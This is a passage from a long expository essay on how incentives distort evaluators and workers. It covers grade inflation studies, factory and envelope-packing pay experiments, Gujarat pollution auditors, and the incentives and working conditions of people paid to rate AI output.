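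A fall of 0.11 is modest, but it is two-thirds of the gap between visiting professors and otherwise similar colleagues, and it could matter to someone whose promotion is borderline. Students may have given lower ratings because they were annoyed with the college, but low ratings affect a professor in the same way whatever the reason. The Wellesley result may understate the risk to a professor who decides on her own to mark strictly, since her students can compare her with more generous colleagues.

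The cap affected some groups more than others. Black students' grades in the affected departments fell by 0.36 points, about twice the average fall. Grades fell by 0.30 among students with the lowest verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and by 0.33 among those with the lowest scores on Wellesley's own test of quantitative reasoning. Latina students' grades fell by only 0.08. Butcher and colleagues think the cap mostly exposed gaps that generous grading had hidden. If everyone used to get at least an A−, the students with the weakest A− had the most to lose. The college could then use the new grades to direct extra teaching to those who needed it. But the researchers also say that increased pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse, and the grades alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

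The Wellesley study shows that the incentive exists, because professors who had to mark more strictly lost both ratings and students. It is weaker evidence that professors had been lenient to avoid those losses. They may have believed that their students deserved the grades, or found it harder to defend a low mark for an essay than for a wrong answer in chemistry. The study also did not measure whether students learned more under the cap, which is presumably what the college wanted most.

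A ceiling's effect also depends on where a university sets it. Gorry (2017), in *The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations*, found that a ceiling of 2.8 reduced both As and Bs, increased lower grades and withdrawals, and significantly lowered course evaluations. A ceiling of 3.2 turned some As into Bs, and its effect on evaluations was smaller and not statistically significant. The second result doesn't necessarily conflict with Wellesley, where the ceiling was higher still, because a small effect can easily be missed in a smaller set of courses. It also makes sense that students would mind a C more than a B. *Exploiting a Grading Policy Shift as an Instrument* similarly used suggested caps at Utah State University's business school, and also concluded that higher grades raise a teacher's ratings.

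### Randomly assigned students at two military academies

If ratings rose only because students were pleased with their grades, they would be a poor measure of teaching, but relying on them might do little harm. It would be more serious if teachers earned high ratings in ways that left students less prepared. Researchers can't easily test for this at an ordinary university, because students choose their teachers and often drop a subject if they do badly in it. At the American military academies, the registrar assigns students to teachers more or less at random, and everyone has to take the next course.

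Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the Air Force Academy to measure how much an introductory calculus professor affected students' scores in that course and in later courses that required calculus, such as engineering. All students in the calculus course followed the same syllabus and sat the same exams. The professors split the marking by question, with one professor marking each question for every student. A professor therefore had almost no chance to give her own students easy marks, so higher scores must reflect something about how she taught.

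Students of higher-rated professors did better in calculus and worse in later courses. This was true for all six of the rating questions that Carrell and West report, although three of the six results for later courses were only marginally significant. The professor who ranked last in effect on later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh in effect on calculus scores. Less experienced professors tended to be better at raising current scores, and senior professors at raising later ones.

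The professors knew the exam questions in advance. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced ones may have kept closely to the tested material while others taught the subject more broadly, though they acknowledge that this is speculation. Keeping to the tested material would be distortion of the kind in Baker's model. Students might also have picked up bad study habits from an easy first course.

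Carrell and West's most striking figure is a correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings by their effect on calculus scores and by their effect on later scores. This needs some caution, because the statistical model behind the rankings implies a correlation of only about −0.15 between the underlying effects, and the relevant estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is safer to conclude that success in the first course is a poor guide to later success than that one usually comes at the expense of the other. The effects are also small. Moving from an average professor to one who was one standard deviation better changed scores by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation in either course. An earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, made the weaker claim that ratings are "poor predictors" of later achievement.

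*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) separates lenient marking from good teaching. In some introductory courses at the Naval Academy, a committee marks a common final exam and the instructor decides the course grade. An instructor whose students do well on the common exam has probably taught them something, while one whose students get better course grades than their exam results would predict is probably an easy marker.

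Instructors who raised exam scores also helped their students in the next course, but easy markers hurt theirs, and the harm was larger than the benefit. In the three-semester calculus sequence, the harm from an easy marker was greatest in the following semester but was still present in the third. It was greater outside science and mathematics, and among women and extroverted students. Insler and colleagues think easy grades mislead students about how difficult the subject is and how much they need to work. The benefits of raising exam scores lasted at the Naval Academy but apparently not at the Air Force Academy. In both studies, a good result in the first course did not guarantee a better one in the next.

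The Naval Academy study also compared students' later performance with their instructors' ratings on Rate My Professors, a public website where students score difficulty separately. Highly rated instructors did more harm to later performance, but once the researchers allowed for how difficult students thought the instructor was, higher ratings went with better later performance. This suggests that ratings partly reflect the quality of teaching and partly reward instructors for being easy. Students choose whether to post, so the scores may not represent the whole class, but the finding is a reason to be wary of discarding student ratings.

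Both studies show that lenient or popular teaching can leave students worse prepared, but not that anyone taught that way to win promotion. Military academies are also unusual, because students elsewhere can leave a subject if the second course is harder than they expected. Leaving might spare them a bad grade or keep them from a career they would have liked.

### Leniency without a bonus

New York's Regents exams show how much teachers can inflate scores without an incentive to do so. Students need to pass several of these exams to graduate from high school, and for many years teachers at the student's own school marked them. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found far fewer scores than expected just below the pass marks and far more just above. They estimated that teachers had raised about 40 per cent of the scores that would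 have fallen just short.

The practice seemed to be a shared custom of sparing students the consequences of narrowly failing. The researchers found that neither teacher bonuses nor the rules that judged schools by their results explained it, although wanting to look good would be an obvious motive. Reforms that began in 2011 ended the re-marking of near misses and later moved marking out of the student's own school, and the manipulation disappeared.

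Students who passed only because of a generous mark were about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate as a result, but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses. A generous mark could allow a student close to dropping out to graduate, but a stronger student might have been better off failing, learning the material properly and retaking the exam.

The teachers falsified scores on a large scale even though they had no measurable financial stake, which suggests that not every generous grade is a response to a reward. A university that stopped using student ratings could still have grade inflation if its teachers dislike disappointing students they see every week. Wellesley's professors may have had both motives, and a cap would limit the effect of either.

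### Lenient teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland

*Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026), a working paper, is the largest study of the long-term effects. It follows high-school students rather than undergraduates, and its main contribution is to separate two forms of lenient grading, which are raising everyone's marks and only turning failures into passes.

To measure general leniency, the researchers predict each student's grade from this year's test score, earlier grades and test scores, absences and similar facts. They then calculate how far a teacher's grades exceed the predictions on average. They measure leniency at the pass mark the same way, but predict the chance of passing instead of the grade. They estimate a teacher's leniency in one year from her grading in other years, so that an unusually good class doesn't make her look lenient.

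Students of teachers who score high on the first measure do worse later on, which is the researchers' main reason for calling a high score inflation. If it meant that a teacher gave students useful skills that tests miss, such as working in groups, her students should do better. The researchers also compare teachers who are equally good at raising test scores and at improving behaviour, because lenient teachers tend to be somewhat weaker at raising scores and slightly better at improving behaviour.

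The Los Angeles data cover 868,217 students between 2004 and 2013, of whom only 55 per cent graduated within five years. Maryland's data, from 2013 to 2023, include college records and earnings, but almost everyone there passes their courses. The study is stronger because it finds similar patterns in two such different places.

For a student whose maths and English teachers were one standard deviation more lenient in general, the effects were small:

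- In Los Angeles, test scores the next year were lower by about 0.02 standard deviations, and the chance of graduating within five years fell by 0.8 percentage points. Both effects were smaller in Maryland.
- In both places, the student was 0.5 points less likely to take the SAT.
- In Maryland, the chance of enrolling in any kind of college the next year fell by 0.6 points, and earnings were lower by $56 to $145 a year over the first six years after high school.

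The paper's much larger headline figure is that a teacher who is one standard deviation more lenient reduces her students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year she teaches. The researchers take the average loss in the first six years, about 0.9 per cent of earnings, and apply it to lifetime earnings of $522,000, which is the value today of money that mostly comes much later. They multiply by 92 students and divide by two, since each student has two of the teachers in question. The loss comes to about $2,300 per student. FutureEd had to correct its article *New Evidence Highlights Potential Long-Term Costs of Grade Inflation*, which reported an earlier estimate of about $160,000, to make clear that the sum was not the loss for each student.

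Even the smaller figure depends on a 0.9 per cent loss lasting for a whole career. The data cannot yet confirm this, and by the seventh year they include less than a third of the original students. The true total is lower if the loss fades as employers learn what people can do, but it could be higher if poor foundations matter more in senior jobs. The calculation is a reasonable way to show that small effects on many people add up, but the exact figure is very uncertain.

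Leniency at the pass mark, by contrast, did not lower later test scores. It reduced a student's chance of repeating a year by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland, and raised the chance of graduating by 0.5 and 0.2 points, though the Los Angeles graduation figure is only marginally significant. Weaker students benefited most because the others were not going to fail. In Maryland, students whose teachers were lenient at the pass mark were more likely to enrol in two-year colleges and less likely to enrol in or finish a four-year degree. They also earned slightly more for the first three years, after which the difference was no longer significant.

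This agrees fairly well with the Regents study. A pass lets a struggling student carry on, whereas a student who gets a B for C-grade work mainly learns that he can stop studying. But the two kinds of leniency are hard to separate. In Los Angeles their correlation across teachers is 0.86, so the estimates rely on the minority of teachers who are generous in one way and not the other.

Denning and colleagues don't show why the teachers were lenient, and they didn't observe how much students studied. High-school teachers don't usually depend on student ratings the way professors do. FutureEd points out that many teachers say administrators press them to allow unlimited retakes or forbid zeros. Others may simply be kind. Lenient teachers may also differ from strict ones in some other way that affects earnings. The researchers' checks make this less likely but can't exclude it, and the paper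 has not yet been peer-reviewed.

### Harvard's vote

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit the number of As. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* puts flat As (those without a minus) at two-thirds of undergraduate letter grades by the previous spring. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* gives 60 per cent for 2025, up from 24 per cent in 2005. On either figure, the most common grade at Harvard was a flat A, which its handbook reserves for "extraordinary distinction". The median graduate's grade point average had risen from 3.56 to 3.83 in fifteen years.

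Supporters of the cap called grade inflation a collective-action problem, meaning that everyone would be better off if all of them changed, but anyone who changes alone loses. Wellesley's results fit this description. A Harvard professor who gave As to a fifth of her class while her colleagues gave them to two-thirds could expect worse ratings and fewer students, and her strictness would hardly affect what a Harvard A means to an employer. Her students would suffer too, because employers would compare their grades with those from easier courses. A rule for everyone removes most of the disadvantage of grading strictly. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, added that the pressure is greatest on teachers without tenure.

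The rule allows As for 20 per cent of the undergraduates in a course, plus four more. The extra four make the most difference in small classes. In a class of 150, 34 students (about 23 per cent) can get an A, while in a class of 10, six (60 per cent) can, and in a class of five or fewer, everyone can. Because Harvard has many small classes, supporters expect the overall share of As to fall to about a third rather than to 20 per cent.

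The cap doesn't limit A− grades, so a professor who wants to please her students can give one to everybody who misses an A. Wellesley's cap on the average would have prevented this. The faculty also voted, by 498 to 157, to award honours by students' average percentile rank in their courses instead of their grade average. That should help to separate students whose transcripts look alike, but the rank will be internal, so employers won't see it. Professors can opt out of the cap if they grade only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty rejected a proposal to let professors award a "satisfactory-plus" in those courses.

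In a February survey by the undergraduate association, 85 per cent of respondents rejected the cap. Richard Thomas, a classics professor, agreed that grade inflation was a real problem but feared that a fixed share of As would "breed cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer, where he thinks students should learn together. The concern is reasonable, since under a binding limit a student who helps a classmate slightly raises the risk of losing her own A. Burt accepted that the cap would discourage collaboration in some courses but thought this "a price worth paying". Other critics objected that the cap interferes with professors' freedom to judge work.

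A limit on As also changes what the grade measures. If a whole class learns more than last year's, the number of As can't rise to reflect it, so an A becomes partly a record of rank. That may help an employer choose between two people from the same course. But it also means that the number of As can't show whether Harvard's teaching is getting better, though grades had already become nearly useless for that.

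Harvard also can't solve the collective-action problem between universities. Students at Wellesley worried about competing for jobs with people from colleges without a cap, and pointed to online application forms that rejected anyone with an average below 3.5. Butcher and colleagues observe that these students took little comfort from the economist's reply that firms which hire on poor information will be poor employers in the long run. Harvard is better known than Wellesley and may find it easier to explain a lower average, and the committee behind the cap hopes that other universities will follow. Harvard's policy takes effect in autumn 2027, so it has no results yet. The faculty will receive a formal review after three years.

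## Randomised experiments with factory workers and auditors

Harvard's cap will apply to every course at once, so the faculty's review will have to compare grades under the cap with grades from earlier years, when the students and much else were different. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning the new incentive at random. Researchers can also pay to measure things that the principal doesn't, for example by hiring inspectors to check every clock that a factory packs.

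### A bonus for quantity in Fujian

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that workers who earn a bonus for quantity will take less care over quality, at least when nobody can tell whose work was careless. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 126 workers at five clock and electronics factories in Fujian, China.

The workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packing wall clocks or pressing components into clock modules. Managers recorded how many units each person finished. They inspected at most 5 per cent of the units for quality and didn't record who had made them, so workers faced little risk of being penalised for careless work.

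Each session took about three days. The researchers first recorded the workers' usual pace. Then half the workers, chosen at random, got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the rest got a letter thanking them for their hard work. In the next round the two groups swapped. In one session, where workers had averaged about 600 units an hour, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each unit above 700. The bonuses came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

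Inspectors checked everything the workers made, in a separate room or after the workers had gone off duty, and noted who had made it. The workers didn't know about the inspections or the experiment. The table gives simple averages, with defects as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made.

| Base pay | Round | Units per hour | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | Before the letters | 67.8 | 1.90% |
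| | Letter of thanks | 89.4 | 2.37% |
| | Bonus | 117.1 | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | Before the letters | 568.1 | 0.13% |
| | Letter of thanks | 575.5 | 0.12% |
| | Bonus | 594.7 | 0.13% |

The best comparison is between the bonus and the letter of thanks, because the same people worked under both for about the same number of hours. Among workers on a flat wage, the bonus raised output by nearly a third, and the defect rate rose by a third. Workers already on piece rates sped up only slightly, and their defect rate hardly changed. After allowing for differences between individuals, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised output by 29.0 per cent for flat-wage workers and 3.7 per cent for piece-rate workers.

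They also estimate that the bonus raised defects by 72 per cent across all workers, but this figure is hard to interpret. They calculated it using the logarithm of the defect rate. A quarter of the worker-hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. Going from no defects to one therefore counts as an enormous proportional increase. They report that changing the tiny number doesn't alter their results, but the simple averages better show the size of the trade-off.

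The bonus clearly distorted workers' effort, shifting it from care to speed, but this doesn't show that it harmed the factories. If each unit can have only one defect, then for every 100 units that the flat-wage workers made after the letter of thanks, they made 131 under the bonus, including about 29 more good units and 2 more bad ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory would lose only if a bad unit cost it more than sixteen times what a good one was worth. That is unlikely for a badly packed clock but quite possible for a burglar alarm that doesn't work. Hong and colleagues also find that output net of defects rose.

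### Why piece-rate workers responded less

The paper's explanation is that piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit. Suppose a worker going x units faster than her comfortable pace needs at least x² in pay to make one more unit. On a flat wage she stays at x = 0, and a bonus of 1 per unit takes her to x = 1. If she already earns 3 per unit, she works at √3, or about 1.73, and the same bonus takes her only to 2. She speeds up by 0.27 instead of 1, so she has less reason to cut back on care.

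This is plausible, but the experiment did not randomise the type of base pay. Three of the four piece-rate groups pressed components into clock modules, while most of the flat-wage workers packed products. Even before the bonus, the piece-rate workers' defect rate was about a fourteenth of the flat-wage workers'. Their job may have given them fewer ways to be careless.

The small change in piece-rate workers' output also makes any trade-off they faced hard to detect. Each 1 per cent of extra output went with about 1.7 per cent more defects among flat-wage workers and 3.8 per cent more among piece-rate workers, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. In the abstract of the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) therefore report a statistically significant trade-off only for flat-wage workers.

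The finding also does not rule out that piece rates harm quality. According to the model, workers on a piece rate already sacrifice some care for speed, so there is less care left for a further bonus to displace. To measure this loss, researchers would have to move some of the workers to a flat wage.

Workers on a flat wage produced about 21 per cent more after receiving the letter of thanks than before, with no increase in defects once the researchers allowed for individual differences. Hong and colleagues think the workers responded to the attention. Practice may also have helped, although everyone already knew the job and output didn't climb steadily during the day. Either way, these workers could apparently go somewhat faster without making more mistakes, which suggests that the extra defects under the bonus came partly from a choice to take less care.

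### Fewer mistakes under a piece rate

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues got a different result from 66 temporary workers, whom an employment agency hired for two days to prepare a charity's fundraising letters. Workers were randomly assigned to earn either the market wage of $9 an hour or $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour at the usual pace. For each envelope, they had to match a letter to its address label, read the letter to see which enclosures belonged with it, and look up the address in a long list to record it. Staff later checked every envelope without knowing how the worker who prepared it was paid.

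| | Flat wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Recording errors per 100 envelopes | 49 | 20 |
| Missing or wrong enclosures per 100 envelopes | 47 | 35 |
| Critical errors per 100 envelopes | 3.4 | 0.3 |

The piece rate paid for quantity but seems to have improved quality instead. The small fall in output could easily be due to chance. The recording errors are the strongest evidence of better quality, because recording was tedious and the piece rate gave workers a reason to skip it. The difference in enclosures is not statistically significant. Critical errors, such as putting one household's letter in another's envelope, show the largest proportional difference, but a single flat-wage worker who spoiled nearly every envelope would produce about the same average and spread.

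The researchers ran a laboratory game with students in San Diego to test their idea that workers see a piece rate as a sign of a vigilant employer. Each round paired a manager with a worker, who chose whether to work slowly or fast and whether to be careless or careful. A quarter of the managers could detect carelessness and could use a piece rate for free. The rest couldn't detect it and had to pay to use a piece rate.

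A worker on a piece rate who has decided to work fast earns 20 points for careful work, whoever the manager is. Careless work earns her 40 if the manager can't detect it and 10 if he can. If q is the chance that he can, careless work earns her 40 − 30q on average, which is less than 20 when q is above two-thirds.

In half the sessions, a computer chose the pay scheme at random, so a worker offered a piece rate learned nothing about the manager. Her chance of being caught if she was careless was only one in four, and careless work earned her more. In the other half, the managers chose the scheme. Those who could detect carelessness usually picked the piece rate and the others almost never did, so a worker offered a piece rate could be nearly certain that the manager would catch careless work. The table gives average care in the version where players kept the same role throughout, with careless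 work scored as 1 and careful work as 2.

| Who chose the pay scheme | Flat pay | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Manager | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The familiar trade-off returned when workers could learn nothing from the piece rate. The game shows that people can draw the inference and act on it, but its rules made the inference correct and profitable. It can't show that the envelope packers reasoned the same way.

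Gratitude was another possible explanation, since the piece-rate workers earned more than the market wage. To test this, the researchers advertised the same job at between $9 and $18 an hour and told workers on arrival that they would get $18. Doubling the wage made little difference to output or to most kinds of error. After adjusting for workers' characteristics, recording errors fell by about half as much as under the piece rate, but the drop could have been due to chance. Gratitude is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though the comparison included only 55 workers, so a modest effect is hard to rule out.

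### What separates the two results

The workers in Fujian were regular employees who had seen how rarely anyone looked at their work. The temporary workers knew nothing about their employer. They had heard that only those who did satisfactory work on the first day would be invited back for the second, and a bad report could lose them later jobs from the agency, so they had reason to be careful even if they inferred nothing from a piece rate.

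Other evidence suggests that observation matters. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, in which a quantity bonus did not lower quality on tasks where managers could see how good each person's work was. They also describe an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. At the windscreen company Lazear studied, output rose under piece rates, and workers had to refit any faulty windscreen at their own expense.

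The size of the incentive may also matter. The Fujian bonus was worth about 40 per cent of base pay and made flat-wage workers much faster, whereas the piece rate for envelopes was worth less and made nobody faster. If workers don't speed up, higher speed can't make them less careful. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues acknowledge that a better field test would use the same job and vary only how much workers know about monitoring, but they would have had to employ temporary workers for much longer to convince them that checking was lax.

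Teachers also do work that isn't measured. Hong and colleagues cite two trials of teacher bonuses, one by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer in Kenya and another in India, as evidence that pay for performance can raise pupils' results on the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. These results don't necessarily show better teaching, because a teacher could raise exam scores by coaching pupils for that exam and leave their other results unchanged. Knowing whether teachers came to work more often and whether pupils kept their advantage later would help distinguish the two, but Hong and colleagues report neither.

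### Auditors who work for the polluter

An inspector can examine a badly packed clock, but the principal may never find out that an auditor's report is false. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, to test whether different incentives would make auditors report more truthfully.

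Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could cause serious pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator wants less pollution and uses the readings in the report as a proxy. A plant with readings above the legal limit risks a fine or closure, so it has a strong incentive to get low readings, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report them.

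Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could lose them for an inaccurate report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' account for the trial's funder, estimates that a thorough audit cost between 20,000 and 40,000 rupees, with textile plants at the top of that range. Most of the trial's plants were textile plants, yet the average payment among all those that reported one was about 24,000 rupees, and auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Several of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or given up auditing because they couldn't do it honestly at a profit.

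The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly read them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't act on them, and lost.

### The new system

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Chance put 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

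- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the plant. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a small profit.
- Independent technical staff, mostly from engineering colleges, repeated the measurements after a random 20 per cent of the auditor's visits. These *backchecks* were unannounced and took place at the same points in the plant, typically about six days later.
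- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings agreed with the backchecks. The researchers ranked the auditors in three groups and paid them 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees per plant.

If each visit has a one-in-five chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invents the readings from ten visits has only about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single disagreement proves little, but a series of readings that are all lower than the backchecks is much harder to attribute to this variation. Developers who pay people to rate AI output use a similar check when they include questions whose answers they already know.

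Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged backchecks at a random sample of plants in the old system. The results did not affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual conditions at plants in both systems.

### What happened to the reports

Under the old system, auditors reported 29 per cent of readings as below the legal limit when they were actually above it, which is falsification rather than gaming. The false readings were seldom very low. For particles in chimney gases, auditors put 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, whereas the backchecks put only 19 per cent there. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit is less likely to attract attention than one far below it.

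In the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. But auditors still put 39 per cent of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they told the truth more often about plants that hadn't hired them. The improvement was much the same as among auditors overall, so the new system didn't work merely by attracting more honest people. This result is more encouraging than the one from New York's Regents exams, where teachers inflated marks without any measurable financial stake. Auditors may feel less sympathy for a factory than teachers do for a failing pupil. But the trial also added checks, so it doesn't show that removing the financial stake would have been enough.

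### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the reduction came mainly from the plants with the highest readings. This is consistent with the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Many plants already had treatment equipment that they weren't using, so they could cut pollution fairly quickly.

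This finding is unusual in the literature on perverse incentives because it shows the effect on the goal itself. Better reports would have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them or if plants had found it cheaper to pay the fines.

A few plants had closed by the final measurements. Slightly more of them were in the old system, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Duflo and colleagues left the closed plants out. They note that counting them as zero pollution would lower the old system's average somewhat and make the new system look a little less effective.

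A separate part of the trial tested whether the regulator could get the same result by inspecting plants more often. It hired recently retired staff to raise inspections from about two to four a year at half of a larger sample of plants. These plants received more citations and more threats of closure. Their pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower than at other plants, but the difference was not statistically significant in the preliminary analysis. The researchers think inspections had little effect because several steps still had to follow before any penalty. The estimated effects of honest audits and extra inspections are close enough that the true effects may be similar.

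### Which part of the package worked?

The trial can't say, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Each part gives auditors a reason to be more honest:

- A plant can't dismiss an auditor whom it didn't choose, and the auditor can't demand extra money for a favourable report, at least not as part of the fee.
- An auditor who expects backchecks risks being caught.
- The higher fee gives the auditor more to lose if the regulator takes away the certificate.

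The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the changes, but for all the auditors in the new system at once, so the delay doesn't isolate its effect. If their reports improved in the second year, the auditors may have wanted the bonus, or they may have learned in the first year that the backchecks were real. Duflo and colleagues find evidence that the bonus had its own effect, but they point out that this evidence doesn't come from random assignment.

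A larger trial could have tested the parts separately. Dividing the plants in this trial among the sixteen possible combinations of the four parts would have left about thirty for each. Researchers can test several parts at once without examining every combination, but they would still have needed more plants to learn whether, say, backchecks work only when someone other than the plant pays the auditor. Separate results would be useful in practice because assigning auditors by lottery is cheap, while backchecks cost more. The researchers recommended that the regulator adopt random assignment, backchecks and fixed payments together, which was the cautious choice given what they knew.

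### Short trials and simple tasks

The Fujian workers had only a day or so to earn the bonus, and they were told by letter that it was temporary. People may work for a day at a pace they couldn't keep up for a month. The effect on output was as strong in the second half of the bonus round as in the first, which suggests that tiredness didn't weaken it within a shift, but not that it would last longer. The effect on quality might also change with time. In a permanent scheme, customers would return faulty alarms and managers would look for the cause, but workers would also have longer to learn which mistakes nobody notices.

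The researchers chose simple tasks because they needed to count mistakes. An inspector can see that a label is missing, but judging whether a programmer has made a system harder to maintain would take far more effort. The trade-off measured in a packing room is therefore a poor guide to its size in jobs where quality is harder to recognise.

The Gujarat trial lasted longer and studied professionals in a real market, but it too was unusual. Researchers raised the money for the central pool and helped to run the new system, so plants had little time and few obvious ways to influence the people doing backchecks, though they might find ways over ten years. Auditors had also volunteered for the new system, which paid better than most of their other work. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

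Other evaluators are also harder to check. A second technician can sample the same chimney a week later and get a comparable number, but two teachers may honestly give the same essay different grades.

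## People paid to rate AI output

An AI company wants its system to give good answers but cannot directly measure how good an answer is. It therefore pays people to say which of two answers is better and trains the system on their choices. These raters also disagree in good faith. Like the auditors in Gujarat, they are both evaluators and agents.

### From a choice to a score

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks one. A *reward model* is a program that learns from many such choices to give each answer a score. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the scores r₁ and r₂ into the chance that a person prefers the first answer:

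chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the one a rater prefers, and a lead of 2.2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 90 per cent. The company then adjusts the AI system until its answers score well. Some training methods skip the reward model and use the raters' choices to adjust the system directly, but they depend on the raters just as much.

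*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the rater's effort. It assumes that a rater considers a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of careful raters would choose the first answer, the share of all raters who choose it is ½ + η(p − ½). When p is 90 per cent and η is one half, that share is 70 per cent, so the reward model learns a lead of about 0.85 for the first answer instead of 2.2.

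### Speed, agreement and check questions

AI companies mostly hire raters through vendors such as GlobalLogic and Telus or online platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier. These firms commonly judge raters on how fast they work, whether they agree with other people, and how they do on check questions.

Speed targets encourage workers to rush. The best recent evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers conducted between April and July 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group. Of the respondents, 69 per cent had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt the time was often too short for accurate work. A third skipped tasks or passed them on every week for this reason. One Telus worker said he had five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and that he was paid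 for only five minutes if he took ten.

On some Outlier projects, workers got no pay for a task they didn't finish within the time limit. In one, raters had two hours to provoke the AI into a bad answer and earned nothing for that time if they failed. That gave raters a reason to call a borderline answer bad as the deadline approached, though the worker who described the project did not say anyone had done so.

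Paying for agreement invites raters to guess the majority view. Suppose a rater prefers the second answer but expects 70 per cent of her colleagues to choose the first. She will match a colleague more often by choosing the first, and colleagues who reason the same way will choose it too, whatever they prefer. Raters who know something the others don't have the most to lose by acting on it. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said in the survey that a reviewer without it had marked them down. The worker said that, instead of examining an appeal, managers often preferred to tell people to raise their average with more good work. This account shows that disagreeing with a reviewer could lower a worker's average, but not that this worker began to copy the reviewers.

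Check questions give raters a reason to be careful only when they suspect they are being checked. One Telus rater said the company scores raters weekly on quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker reported a 97 per cent accuracy target. Only 14 per cent of respondents thought their employer had made the standards completely clear. Vague standards may be harder to game, but they also make it harder for honest raters to do what the company wants.

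The survey can't show how common any of this is. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which want better conditions for these workers, recruited through social media and worker networks, and that probably attracted people with complaints. They also didn't compare anyone's ratings with correct ones. The workers plainly had something at stake, and many say they rushed or skipped tasks, but the survey's only evidence of harm to the ratings is the workers' own judgement.

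### Google's raters

GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters for Google in the spring of 2025, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Those hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. Raters for Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had reported pay as low as $14 an hour and pressure to work fast, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

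The pressure partly comes from competition between vendors. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, recalled the head of the Google rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet won the project. Such a vendor is itself an agent, and it passes its incentive on to the raters. GlobalLogic also restricted conversation on its internal channels after union members used them to circulate a survey about pay. Fraizer reports that moderators are no longer allowed to ask each other many questions, though they must still reach 97 per cent accuracy.

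Google replied that the raters are "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", and that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent, is responsible for their conditions. Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* reports that Google gave much the same answer after more than 200 GlobalLogic contractors lost their jobs that August. Google didn't dispute the pay or the time limits in either statement. Legal responsibility also has little bearing on the quality of the ratings, since a rushed rating is no better when a contractor sets the time limit.

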